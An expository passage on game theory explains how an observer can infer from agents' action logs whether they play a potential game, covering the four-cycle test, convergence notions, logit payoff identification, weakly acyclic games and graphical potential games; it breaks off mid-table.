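# Inferring from learning trajectories whether AI agents play a potential game

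## What is a potential game, and what can an observer see?

A potential game is a situation with several decision-makers in which a single function of everyone's actions, called the potential, tracks how much each one gains by changing its own action. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the general theory in 1996. Economists, traffic engineers and computer scientists have used it since, largely because many simple learning rules converge in such games.

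An outside observer of AI agents often has a log of what several agents did in each round but does not know what any of them earned. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) gives the examples of advertising platforms with proprietary rebate rules, road tolls, and bonus schemes on labour platforms, where people can record the behaviour but cannot see the payout rule. The observer can then ask whether behaviour that settles means the game has a potential, and what behaviour that cycles implies about the payoffs.

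### Games, learning rules and trajectories

A game consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each agent at every combination of actions. Agent i's payoff is uᵢ(a, s) when it plays action a and the other agents play s. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions at which no agent can raise its payoff by changing only its own action. Some games have such an equilibrium only if agents randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over an agent's actions, and a pure equilibrium is one in which no agent randomises.

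The definition of equilibrium leaves out how agents reach one, which depends on their learning rules. A learning rule turns what an agent has observed so far into probabilities for its next action. The simplest rule is best response, in which the agent plays the action with the highest payoff against the others' current actions. Logit response is a noisy version, in which the probability of action a is proportional to exp(β·uᵢ(a, s)). β (beta) measures how strongly payoffs affect the choice. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random. If one of two actions has a payoff 1 higher than the other, a logit responder picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5.

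A rule must also specify whether only one agent may change its action at each step (one-at-a-time updating) or all of them may (simultaneous updating). *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (2015) treats the choice of who revises as part of the dynamics, and notes that when agents may revise together, the combinations of actions that survive as the noise vanishes need not be Nash equilibria, even in a potential game.

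The game, learning rule and timetable together generate a trajectory, which is the sequence of action combinations played from round to round. The observer sees only this trajectory.

### One function for everyone's incentives

Suppose agent i switches from action a to action b while the others keep playing s. Its payoff changes by uᵢ(b, s) − uᵢ(a, s), and the potential Φ changes by Φ(b, s) − Φ(a, s). There are several kinds of potential, which differ in how closely these two changes must agree.

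| Kind of potential | Condition, for every agent i, all its actions a and b, and all s |
|---|---|
| Exact | uᵢ(b, s) − uᵢ(a, s) = Φ(b, s) − Φ(a, s) |
| Weighted | uᵢ(b, s) − uᵢ(a, s) = wᵢ · [Φ(b, s) − Φ(a, s)], with a fixed weight wᵢ > 0 for each agent |
| Ordinal | uᵢ(b, s) − uᵢ(a, s) > 0 if and only if Φ(b, s) − Φ(a, s) > 0 |
| Generalised ordinal | if uᵢ(b, s) − uᵢ(a, s) > 0, then Φ(b, s) − Φ(a, s) > 0 |

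Every exact potential is also a weighted one, every weighted potential is ordinal, and every ordinal potential is generalised ordinal. *On Coset Weighted Potential Game* (2019) points out that dividing each agent's payoffs by its weight turns a weighted potential game into an exact one. Ordinal and generalised ordinal potentials differ only when an agent switches actions and its payoff stays the same. An ordinal potential must then also stay the same, whereas a generalised ordinal potential may rise or fall.

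Even the weakest of these conditions explains why play tends to settle. An improvement path is a sequence of action changes in which one agent moves at a time and each change raises that agent's payoff. The potential rises at every step, so the path can never return to an earlier combination of actions. If there are finitely many combinations, the path must stop, and it can stop only where no agent can raise its payoff by changing only its own action, which is a pure Nash equilibrium.

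Road traffic is the standard everyday example of a potential game. Suppose three cars must each choose between two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes with one car on it, 20 with two and 30 with three. Road B takes 15, 25 and 35. To compute the potential, add up each road's delays with one car, two cars and so on, up to the number of cars on it, then put a minus sign in front of the total. With all three cars on road A, the potential is −(10 + 20 + 30) = −60. If one driver moves to road B, that driver's trip falls from 30 minutes to 15, and the potential rises by the same 15, to −(10 + 20) − 15 = −45. The two changes always match, because the switch removes the last term of the old road's sum and adds a new last term to the other road's sum, and these terms are the driver's own delays before and after. After this move, no driver can gain by switching roads, so the traffic is at an equilibrium.

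Games of this form are called congestion games. Each agent chooses some resources, and the payoff from a resource depends only on how many agents use it. Robert Rosenthal studied them in 1973, before there was a general theory of potential games. Yildiz (2024) states in *Potential Games*, lecture slides for a graduate course at MIT, that every congestion game has an exact potential and that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to some congestion game.

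### The four-cycle test

Monderer and Shapley found a way to check from the payoffs whether a potential exists, without searching for Φ. Sandholm (2009) states the check in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*. Two agents, each with two chosen actions, change actions in turn and then change back, while everyone else's actions stay fixed. This makes a loop of four moves. The gain from each move is the change in the moving agent's own payoff. An exact potential exists if and only if these gains sum to zero around every such loop.

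Three small games illustrate the test. In the coordination game, both agents get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they do not. In matching pennies, agent 1 gets +1 if the actions match and −1 if they differ, and agent 2 gets the opposite. In the prisoner's dilemma, with Yildiz's numbers, both agents get 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. In the dilemma, A means "cooperate" and B means "defect".

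| Move | Coordination | Matching pennies | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 goes from A to B while agent 1 plays A | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Agent 1 goes from A to B while agent 2 plays B | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Agent 2 goes back to A while agent 1 plays B | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Agent 1 goes back to A while agent 2 plays A | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Sum | 0 | +8 | 0 |

Matching pennies fails as badly as a game can. Every move around the loop is an improvement for the agent that makes it, so any potential, even a generalised ordinal one, would have to rise four times and end where it began. (Travelled the other way, the loop sums to −8.)

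If the gains sum to zero around every loop of four moves, they also sum to zero around longer loops. Swapping two successive moves by different agents in a long loop changes the total gain by the sum around one four-move loop, which is zero. Repeated swaps can therefore group all of agent 1's moves together, then all of agent 2's, and so on, without changing the total. Each agent then leaves its starting action and returns to it while nobody else moves, so its gains cancel.

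If the game passes the test, the potential is easy to compute. We can assign any value to one combination of actions, then reach the others by changing one agent's action at a time, adding that agent's change in payoff at each step. In the prisoner's dilemma, starting from 0 at mutual cooperation, this gives 1 when exactly one agent defects and 2 when both do.

A nonzero sum, however, rules out only an exact potential. Tripling agent 1's payoffs in the coordination game makes the sum −1 + 3 − 1 + 3 = 4, but this changes only the units of those payoffs, and a weighted potential still exists. In a subtler case from Yildiz, agent 2's payoff at mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma rises from 1 to 2. The loop then sums to −1, and rescaling the agents' payoffs cannot make it zero, because agent 1 gains the same amount from defecting whatever agent 2 does, while agent 2 gains twice as much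 against a defector as against a cooperator. The signs of the gains have not changed, so the game still has an ordinal potential.

When actions are continuous quantities, the four-move test becomes a condition on derivatives. For every pair of agents, ∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ must equal ∂²uⱼ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, where xᵢ is agent i's quantity. Yildiz applies this to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output sets the price. The condition holds if and only if price falls linearly with total output. If the price curve bends, the game has no exact potential, but it still has an ordinal one when all firms share the same constant unit cost. This ordinal potential is the product of all the firms' quantities, times the margin of price over cost. For any one firm, that equals its own profit multiplied by the other firms' quantities, so as long as those quantities are positive, a change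 in the firm's output moves its profit and the potential in the same direction.

### A potential is not a measure of welfare

The prisoner's dilemma passes the four-cycle test, and its potential is highest at mutual defection. The total payoff there is 2, the lowest in the game, while mutual cooperation has the highest total, 10. If agents start at mutual cooperation and change actions one at a time, each to raise its own payoff, every change raises the potential and they always end at mutual defection.

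Papers in this field often describe potential games in terms that can make them sound more cooperative than they are. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010), for instance, splits any game into a potential part and a conflict part, and presents the potential part as equivalent to a game of common interest. That equivalence covers only each agent's incentive to change its own action while the others keep theirs fixed, and leaves out how the change affects the others. In Sandholm's version of the definition, a game has an exact potential Φ if and only if each agent's payoff is the sum of Φ, which all agents share, and a second term that depends only on what the other agents do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second term is 5 when the other agent cooperates and −1 when it defects. An agent that switches to defection raises its own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 5, but the potential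 rises by 1 because it tracks only the switching agent's gain.

The traffic example is a milder case. At equilibrium, the three cars spend a total of 55 minutes on the road, while the potential, which measures something different, is −45. An observer who proved that a group of AI agents has a potential would learn that their incentives fit together in a certain way. The agents could be cooperating, colluding against customers or harming one another.

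### Three meanings of convergence

Researchers use "convergence" for at least three different events, and a trajectory may show one of them without the others.

The agents' actions may stop changing. In the coordination game, two agents that best-respond one at a time match after at most one move and then keep the same actions. An observer can see this directly in the log, though a finite log cannot rule out a later change.

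Mixed strategies may converge while actions keep varying. In matching pennies, an agent whose probabilities have settled at one half each will keep playing both heads and tails. Some authors call this convergence of strategies day-to-day or last-iterate convergence, and *From Weak Learning to Strong Learning in Fictitious Play Type Algorithms* (2015) calls it strong convergence when the strategies approach equilibrium. It is hard to verify from outside because a single round doesn't reveal the probabilities. The observer has to estimate them over many rounds and assume they stayed constant throughout.

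Finally, the share of rounds spent on each action, or on each combination of actions, may approach a fixed value over time. An observer can infer far less from this. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) plots two learning rules in matching pennies whose mixed strategies circle the equilibrium without approaching it, while their time averages converge to it. Under another rule, fictitious play, each agent best-responds to the others' past action frequencies. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), if one of two agents has only two actions, fictitious play ends either at a pure equilibrium or in a loop through four combinations of actions. If such a loop is stable, the time averages along it approach a Nash equilibrium even though the actions keep changing.

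The distinction matters because the best-known guarantees are about averages. A no-regret learner is an agent whose average payoff falls short of that of its best fixed action in hindsight by at most an amount that shrinks to zero over time. When two such learners play a zero-sum game, their time-averaged strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, but *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) stresses that their day-to-day behaviour may not. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) notes that learning dynamics in general typically converge only on average, not in actual behaviour. A reader told that "the agents converged to equilibrium" should therefore check whether this refers to their average strategies or their actual behaviour.

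When agents use logit responses with a fixed β, only the frequencies of play can settle. Every action keeps a positive probability, so agents never stop switching actions, and each agent's probabilities jump whenever another agent switches. The long-run share of time that the process spends in each combination of actions is its stationary distribution. Logit play has a stationary distribution in any finite game, but *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) notes that in a potential game this distribution is an explicit function of the potential.

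### What choices reveal about payoffs

Suppose the observer knows that an agent is a logit responder and has watched it for a long time. How much of its payoff function can the observer recover? An and Du prove an exact answer. Divide the probability of action a by the probability of action b, given that the others play s. The denominators in the logit formula cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

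uᵢ(a, s) − uᵢ(b, s) = (1/β) · [log P(a | s) − log P(b | s)].

An observer can therefore infer only the payoff differences between an agent's own actions, for each s seen often enough. Adding the same amount to all of the agent's payoffs at a given s leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and this amount can differ for each s. If β is unknown, the scale of the payoff differences is unknown too. An agent that picks A 73% of the time may gain 1 by choosing A over the other action at β = 1, or 0.1 at β = 10.

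The undetermined amounts can change which outcomes are best for the agents. If we subtract 5 from each agent's payoff in the earlier prisoner's dilemma whenever the other agent cooperates, each agent gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, regardless of what the other does, and mutual defection becomes the best outcome for both. Every gain from switching is the same as before, so the potential is the same and logit responders behave identically. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) calls such games strategically equivalent. An observer therefore can't tell from any record of play, however long, whether mutual defection is better or worse for these two agents than mutual cooperation.

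This ignorance doesn't prevent an observer from testing whether a potential exists, because the four-cycle test uses only the gains of the agent that moves, which choices reveal. Not knowing the scale of the payoffs is a more serious problem. Agents with different and unknown values of β look to the observer like agents with payoffs in different units, and the coordination game with tripled payoffs shows how that affects the four-cycle sum. Without outside knowledge of β, an observer may be able to establish that the game has a weighted potential, but not whether that potential is exact.

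This inference requires the agents' recorded actions to vary. If two agents have defected in every round, the observer learns at most that defection is no worse than cooperation against a defector. The record doesn't show the gains from defecting against a cooperator, which make up half of the loop. The observer therefore learns least when play has fully converged and actions no longer change. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) estimates the whole set of payoff functions compatible with observed equilibrium play, rather than a single function, because many functions fit even when the observer knows the equilibrium exactly. An and Du instead use the period before agents settle, when they still try actions that they will later abandon.

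Agents that meet repeatedly may consider future rounds when they choose. An agent that cooperates today because defection would bring retaliation tomorrow behaves as if cooperation had the higher payoff, although its payoff in a single round is lower. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (2026) shows formally that choices in a dynamic game depend on differences in the total value of actions, including future value, so an observer cannot infer the payoff of a single period from them without further variation in the data. The observer instead recovers the agent's effective payoffs, which are the payoffs that best account for how its choices respond to the other agents. These may differ from the reward in a training run or the objective in a prompt.

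A language-model agent's stated objective can differ from the one that describes its behaviour, sometimes in ways that bear on the potential. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Gemini Pro play a linear Cournot game and a game of bidding for network capacity. When told to maximise their profit in the current round only, the agents reached the Nash equilibrium. When told to maximise their own cumulative profit, with a hint about how mutual restraint could pay, two agents in the bidding game moved close to the outcome with the largest total payoff. The prompt recommended signalling cooperation and punishing exploitation, so this is poor evidence of spontaneous generosity. But the stated objective was still the agent's own profit, and Yao and colleagues needed a different formula to describe the behaviour: own payoff, plus a weight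 θᵢ times the estimated payoffs of the others, minus a penalty of strength γᵢ for deviating from the others' quantities.

With the designer's payoffs, the Cournot game has an exact potential because the mixed derivative is −1 for every agent. With the fitted payoffs, the derivative becomes −(1 + θᵢ − γᵢ), so agents with unequal concern for one another lose the exact potential unless θᵢ − γᵢ is the same for all of them. They still have a weighted potential as long as 1 + θᵢ − γᵢ has the same sign for everyone. In the fitted model, θᵢ also shrinks as the last round approaches and drops almost to zero after a rival defects, so the effective payoffs change during play and no single fixed game describes the whole trajectory.

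Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, measured the gap between instructions and effective payoffs more systematically. They told three language models what to value (own income, the partner's income, equality, the environment) and had them play three social dilemmas against scripted partners. They then estimated payoff weights from the models' choices, using a logit rule that allowed for short-sightedness, habit and random lapses. The estimates generally followed the instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 depending on the game, but there were large exceptions. Agents instructed to value only the environment, an intended weight of 1, had an average estimated weight of 0.99 in a game about averting a collective loss but 0.42 in a game about sharing a depletable resource. Models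 fitted in one game kept some predictive power in the others, so the estimates are not just artefacts of a single setting. But an observer who knows an agent's instructions, or has estimated its effective payoffs in another game, still has to estimate its payoffs in the current game.

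## Does a potential exist whenever improvement always ends?

In a finite game with a potential, every improvement path ends, whichever combination it starts from and whichever agent moves next. Monderer and Shapley called this the finite improvement property and proved in 1996 that every finite game with this property has a generalised ordinal potential. Their theorem is the oldest result that uses convergence to infer a property of the payoffs.

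*Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* (Milchtaich, 2026) gives a short proof that a potential exists whenever every improvement path ends. No path can visit the same combination twice, because the agents could then repeat that loop forever. Each combination s therefore has a longest improvement path starting from it. The potential is Φ(s) = −L(s), where L(s) is the number of moves in that path.

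We still need to check that Φ rises whenever an agent improves its payoff. Suppose an agent gains by a move that takes play from s to t. Adding this move to the start of the longest improvement path from t, which has L(t) moves, gives an improvement path from s with L(t) + 1 moves. The longest path from s is at least as long, so L(s) ≥ L(t) + 1, and Φ(t) exceeds Φ(s) by at least 1.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the longest improvement path from mutual cooperation has two moves, as each agent defects in turn. It has one move if one agent already defects and none at mutual defection, so Φ is −2, −1 and 0 respectively. Up to a constant, this is the exact potential found earlier, but only because every gain in that game is 1. Φ counts moves regardless of how much the agent gains from each. In Yildiz's variant, where agent 2 gets 2 at mutual defection, the improvement paths and Φ are the same as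 before, yet no exact or weighted potential exists. An observer therefore cannot infer an exact potential just from knowing that every improvement path ends.

### Ties between actions

If no agent is ever indifferent between two of its actions, the potential is ordinal. Suppose Φ rises when an agent moves from s to t. The agent's payoff must change, because the agent is not indifferent. If the payoff fell, moving back would be an improvement, so Φ would also rise on the way back, which is impossible. So the payoff must rise.

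A single tie can make this argument fail. Take matching pennies, where agent 1 wants to match and agent 2 wants to differ, and set agent 2's payoff to 0 whenever agent 1 plays A. If agent 1 starts at A and agent 2 at B, agent 1 moves to B, agent 2 moves to A, and agent 1 moves back to A. Play then stops because agent 2 no longer gains by returning to B. Every improvement path in this game ends, and Φ takes the values −3, −2, −1 and 0 along this one. But the game has no ordinal potential, because the potential would have to rise at each of the three moves and still be equal at the first and last combinations, between which agent 2 is indifferent.

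*A Characterization of Ordinal Potential Games* (1996) shows that a finite game has an ordinal potential if and only if it has no loop of this kind, where at least one move raises the mover's payoff and no move lowers it. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) equates the finite improvement property with having an ordinal potential, which is correct only for games without such a loop.

The example is also fragile, because the improvements would cycle forever if agent 2 gained anything at all from the last move. Le Roux (2014), in *On terminating improvement in two-player games*, observes that many potential games have the finite improvement property "by chance" in this sense, and that changing one payoff may destroy the property.

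### When only some improvement paths end

A game is weakly acyclic if, from every combination of actions, at least one improvement path reaches a pure equilibrium, though other paths may cycle. Peyton Young introduced the idea in 1993, in a version that used best responses. Milchtaich shows that a game is weakly acyclic if and only if it has a weak potential, a function that increases under at least one improving move from every combination that is not an equilibrium. Other improving moves may lower it. One weak potential is the negative of the number of moves on the shortest improvement path to an equilibrium, because the first move along that path raises it by 1.

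A game from *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* shows the difference. It is matching pennies with a third action, Exit. An agent that exits gets −0.5, and an agent that keeps playing when the other exits gets −1. Each cell gives agent 1's payoff, then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2: Heads | Agent 2: Tails | Agent 2: Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, −0.5 |
| Agent 1: Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, −0.5 |
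| Agent 1: Exit | −0.5, −1 | −0.5, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

The only pure equilibrium is for both agents to exit. While both are playing, the loser can improve either by switching between heads and tails or by exiting. If the loser always switches, play cycles through the four heads-and-tails combinations forever, so the game has no potential of any of the four kinds defined earlier. If the loser exits, either the other agent can improve by exiting too, which ends play, or the agent that exited can improve by returning with the action that now wins.

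Suppose each step is a random choice between the two improving moves, with equal probability. Play ends as soon as two exits come in a row, so it lasts as long as it takes to get two heads in a row with a fair coin, which is six tosses on average. The probability that agents are still moving after 20 moves is below 2%.

Le Roux proves the general result that a finite game is weakly acyclic if and only if a random improvement process without memory reaches an equilibrium with probability 1. If every combination has some improvement path to an equilibrium, the process has at least a fixed positive chance of following one in each long enough stretch of moves, so the probability that it never does so shrinks to zero. If some combination has no such path, a process that starts there cannot reach an equilibrium. So an observer who knew that random improvement reaches an equilibrium with probability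 1 from every start could infer that the game has a weak potential, but nothing stronger.

Agents with the same payoffs can cycle forever or settle for certain, depending on how they choose among improvements. In the exit game, switching gives the loser 1 and exiting gives it only −0.5, so agents that always best-respond never leave the loop. *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* (Marden, Young and colleagues, 2009) gives a game with three actions per agent in which a loop of four action combinations has a single way out. To take it, an agent must accept a payoff of 0.1 when its best response would earn 1. The paper also presents a trial-and-error rule for agents that see only their own actions and payoffs. If the agents experiment rarely enough, they eventually spend nearly all their time at an equilibrium in any weakly acyclic game, so the success of learners like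 these is not evidence of a potential.

Weakly acyclic games without a potential also arise in ordinary settings. One example is a congestion game in which each driver picks one road and drivers differ in how much they mind the traffic on each. *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games* (2012) credits Milchtaich with proving that such games are weakly acyclic. Other examples are games in which agents move in turn and see all earlier moves. An agent's strategy in these games includes plans for situations that never come up, and the agent can change those plans without lowering its payoff while improving its play elsewhere. Milchtaich shows that this can make even best responses cycle, although a path to an equilibrium always exists.

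### How common are games that settle without a potential?

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) considers all games in which no agent is ever indifferent and at least one pure equilibrium exists. It proves that when there are many agents relative to the number of actions, all but an exponentially small share of these games are weakly acyclic. The share with a potential is at most e^(−cn·2ⁿ), where n is the number of agents and c is a positive constant.

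Cycles are common because they can occur in so many places. If we fix the actions of all agents but two, the remaining two-agent game has a best-response cycle with probability at least 1/8, and the number of ways to fix the others grows exponentially with n. But most combinations of actions also have many improving moves leading out of them, so agents that revise in random order eventually leave the cycle. Johnston and colleagues cite an earlier result that about 37% (1/e) of large random games have no pure equilibrium. In nearly all of the other 63%, agents that best-respond one at a time in random order settle, yet almost none of these games has a potential.

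The results change somewhat when the number of agents is fixed and the number of actions grows. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) report in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* that, with three agents, about 98.7% of the games with a pure equilibrium have best-response paths from every non-equilibrium combination of actions to every equilibrium. With two agents, the share of games with a pure equilibrium that are weakly acyclic falls to zero under best responses but rises to one when any improvement is allowed.

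These shares weight every pattern of preferences equally, but real payoffs are not random draws. Ordinary congestion games, for example, have an exact potential whatever the delays on each road. Still, the counts suggest that an observer needs some reason beyond play settling to expect a potential, such as agents sharing resources.

### What a finite record can refute or confirm

The finite improvement property requires every improvement path from every starting point to end, and a log contains only a few of these paths. A potential is therefore much easier to rule out than to confirm.

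One complete improvement cycle rules out an ordinal potential, and even a generalised ordinal one. The moves can come from different runs, provided the payoffs stayed the same. But the observer must know that each move improved the moving agent's payoff while the other agents kept their actions fixed. A logit responder at β = 1 has a 27% chance of picking an action worth 1 less than its alternative, so two such agents in the coordination game will sometimes go round the whole loop by mistake, even though that game has an exact potential.

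Runs that converge are much weaker evidence. Suppose random improvement in the exit game starts with both agents on heads. At each of the four heads-and-tails combinations, there is a 1/4 chance that the loser exits and the other agent follows. Otherwise play moves to the next combination in the loop. The chance of returning to the start is (3/4)⁴, or 32%. The other 68% of runs reach the equilibrium without visiting any combination twice, and any one of them alone could have come from a game with a potential.

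A convergent run can leave many of the agents' preferences unknown. Suppose three agents each choose between actions 0 and 1, and no agent is ever indifferent. There are eight combinations of actions and twelve comparisons, where a comparison is one agent's preference between its two actions given what the others do. All three agents start at 0. Agent 3 switches to 1, then agent 2, then agent 1, and after that no agent moves, though each has chances to. If every move was an improvement, we can infer five of the twelve comparisons, three from the moves and two from agents 2 and 3 staying at the final combination.

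The record leaves the other seven comparisons open, so 2⁷ = 128 patterns of preferences fit it. Of these, 73 have an ordinal potential and 55 contain an improvement cycle. In one of the 55, agent 3 would have gained by switching back to 0 after agent 2's move, and agent 2 would then have gained by switching back too, returning play to the start. Neither preference appears in the log because agent 1 happened to move first. A potential exists in 57% of the patterns that fit the record and 45% of all 4,096 possible patterns, so the run is only weak evidence that the agents' game has one.

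The number of loops grows quickly with more agents. In the table, a loop is a closed sequence of single-agent changes that visits no combination twice. The last column gives the share of games without indifference that have an ordinal potential. The loop counts are from *Total number of cycles in the binary n-cube* (Dekel, 2003), and the shares follow from *Number of acyclic orientations of the edges of an n-dimensional cube* (Scroggs, 2020).

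| Agents with two actions each | Combinations | Comparisons | Loops | Share with an ordinal potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 28 | 45% |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 14,704 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 32 | 80 | 51,109,385,408 | 0.004% |

The share also falls as agents have more actions. For two agents, Harborth's counts in *Acyclic orientations of Hamming graph (K_n) x (K_n)* imply that it is 87.5% with two actions each, 41% with three and about 6% with four.

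Once the observer knows the direction of all 80 comparisons, a computer can quickly check whether any of the 51 billion loops consists entirely of improvements, without the agents having to travel round them. Sometimes fewer comparisons are enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, an observer who has seen agent 1 prefer defection both against a cooperator and against a defector can rule out a cycle, because any loop would require agent 1 to switch back to cooperation. But in general the record must include every comparison that could close a loop, and agents that settle quickly try few of them. Ten agents with two actions each have 5,120 comparisons, and twenty have more than 10 million.

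Testing for a weak potential can be hard even when all payoffs are known. Zhao and Chai (2024), in *A Sufficient Condition for Weakly Acyclic games with Applications*, note that checking weak acyclicity is PSPACE-complete in the worst case, so a fast method for all games is unlikely to exist. The difficulty arises when a short rule describes a game with a huge number of combinations of actions. If the full payoff table is small enough to write out, a computer can work backwards from the equilibria and check whether it reaches every combination.

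## What if each agent is affected only by some of the others?

A game with twenty agents and two actions each has more than 10 million comparisons because each agent's preference may depend on what all nineteen others do. Often it depends on only a few. *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2001) gives the examples of salespeople who compete only with those in adjacent regions and computers that balance load only with neighbouring machines.

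Graphical games describe such situations. Each agent is a node in a graph, and links join some pairs of agents. Linked agents are neighbours, and each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and its neighbours' actions. Agents further away can still affect it indirectly by causing a neighbour to change its action. If twenty agents form a line and each is affected only by the agents next to it, the number of comparisons falls to 76.

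A potential is a single function of everyone's actions, so for twenty agents with two actions each, it assigns a number to each of 1,048,576 combinations. When each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and its neighbours' actions, an exact potential must be a sum of terms that each involve only agents who are all neighbours of one another. This gives an observer extra ways to show that no exact potential exists.

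### Markov random fields and the Hammersley-Clifford theorem

The proof turns the potential into a probability distribution and then applies a theorem from probability theory. It needs three definitions, all relative to a given graph.

- A clique is a set of agents in which every two are neighbours. It is maximal if no agent outside it is a neighbour of all its members. If agents 1, 2 and 3 form a line, the maximal cliques are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. If agents 1 and 3 are also neighbours, the only maximal clique is {1, 2, 3}.
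- A Markov random field is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which each agent's action depends on the others only through its neighbours. Once we know what the neighbours are doing, the remaining agents' actions tell us nothing more about it.
- A Gibbs distribution is a joint distribution in which the probability of each combination is a product of factors, one per maximal clique. Each factor depends only on the actions of that clique's members.

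By the Hammersley-Clifford theorem, a distribution that gives every combination a positive probability is a Markov random field if and only if it is a Gibbs distribution. John Hammersley and Peter Clifford proved this in 1971. They found the positivity condition unnatural and delayed publication, hoping to relax it, according to Langseth's lecture slides *The Hammersley-Clifford Theorem and its Impact on Modern Statistics*.

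Moussouris showed in 1974 that the theorem needs the condition. In his counterexample, four agents with two actions each form a ring. Eight of the sixteen combinations of actions have probability 1/8 each, and the rest have probability 0. This distribution is a Markov random field but not a Gibbs distribution. Each pair of neighbours plays all four of its possible pairs of actions some of the time, so every factor in a Gibbs distribution would have to be positive, and all sixteen combinations would then have positive probability.

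### Why the potential is a sum of local terms

Suppose a graphical game has an exact potential Φ, and give each combination of actions a probability proportional to exp(Φ). These probabilities are only a device for the proof, and the agents need not play this way. Payoffs are finite, so Φ is finite and every probability is positive.

Now fix the actions s of everyone except agent i. The probability that agent i plays a is

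P(a | s) = 1 / Σ_b exp(Φ(b, s) − Φ(a, s)),

where the sum runs over all of agent i's actions b. Each difference in Φ equals a difference in agent i's own payoff, which depends only on its neighbours' actions. The distribution is therefore a Markov random field, and by the Hammersley-Clifford theorem it is also a Gibbs distribution. Taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum:

Φ(x) = Σ_C φ_C(x_C),

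where C runs over the maximal cliques and x_C is the list of actions of the agents in C. The constant of proportionality can go into any one of the terms. The functions φ_C are the local potentials.

Ortiz (2015) gives this proof in *Graphical Potential Games*. Babichenko and Tamuz (2014) had already proved the same decomposition in a paper with the same title. Their paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and they describe Ortiz's work as independent and later.

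Babichenko and Tamuz show that the distribution is a Markov random field by looking at pairs of agents who are not neighbours. For two-action games, let us define agent i's sensitivity to agent j as the change in i's gain from switching from 0 to 1 when j also switches from 0 to 1. Agents who are not neighbours have zero sensitivity to each other. If everyone else's actions stay fixed, this means that

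Φ(0, 0) + Φ(1, 1) = Φ(0, 1) + Φ(1, 0),

where the two entries are the actions of i and j. In terms of probabilities, P(0, 0) · P(1, 1) = P(0, 1) · P(1, 0), so the two agents' actions are independent once we know everyone else's. If this holds for every pair of non-neighbours, a positive distribution is a Markov random field. The same argument works with more actions, taking two actions of each agent at a time.

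For three agents in a line, this equation gives the decomposition directly. Agents 1 and 3 are not neighbours, so

Φ(x₁, x₂, x₃) = Φ(x₁, x₂, 0) + [Φ(0, x₂, x₃) − Φ(0, x₂, 0)].

The first term involves only agents 1 and 2, and the bracket involves only agents 2 and 3. *The Hammersley-Clifford theorem* (Gill, 2011) proves the theorem for any graph in a similar way, using longer alternating sums.

Ortiz extends the decomposition to weighted potentials, and to a wider class in which each change in payoff is an increasing function of the change in the potential. He then uses it in a theorem for inferring a potential from the convergence of noisy best responses. Babichenko and Tamuz prove, conversely, that every sum of local potentials on a graph is the potential of some graphical game on that graph. They also show that each agent's payoff in such a game must be the sum of the local potentials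 of the cliques it belongs to, plus any function of its neighbours' actions alone.

Someone who observes only the agents' choices cannot detect that last function, so they can count two agents as neighbours only if one's action changes how much the other gains by switching actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the two agents count as unlinked, because each gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does.

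### Trees, rings and grids

In a tree, a grid, or a ring of four or more agents, an agent's neighbours are never neighbours of each other. The maximal cliques are then the links themselves, so each local potential involves only two agents. (A ring of three is itself a clique.)

Ortiz stresses how restrictive an exact potential is. By definition, an agent inside a square grid could respond to its four neighbours in any way, but an exact potential requires the agent's gain from switching to be a sum of four terms, one for each neighbour. It also requires the agents at both ends of a link to share the same function for that link.

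The four-cycle test shows why. When agents 1 and 2 move around a loop, their gains sum to zero exactly when they are equally sensitive to each other. If the agents form a line, agent 3 does not affect agent 1, so agent 1's sensitivity to agent 2 is the same whatever agent 3 does. In a potential game, agent 2's sensitivity to agent 1 must equal agent 1's sensitivity to agent 2, so it cannot depend on agent 3 either.

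We can compare two games on this line. In the matching game, each agent gets 1 for every neighbour that plays the same action. The tool game is a version of what economists call a best-shot public good game. Action 1 means buying a tool, at a cost of 0.5, that neighbours can borrow. Access to a tool is worth 1, so a buyer gets 0.5, a non-buyer with a neighbour who bought gets 1, and anyone else gets 0. The table shows the payoffs of agent 2, in the middle.

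| Agents 1 and 3 play | Matching: payoff from 0 | Matching: payoff from 1 | Matching: gain | Tool: payoff from 0 | Tool: payoff from 1 | Tool: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
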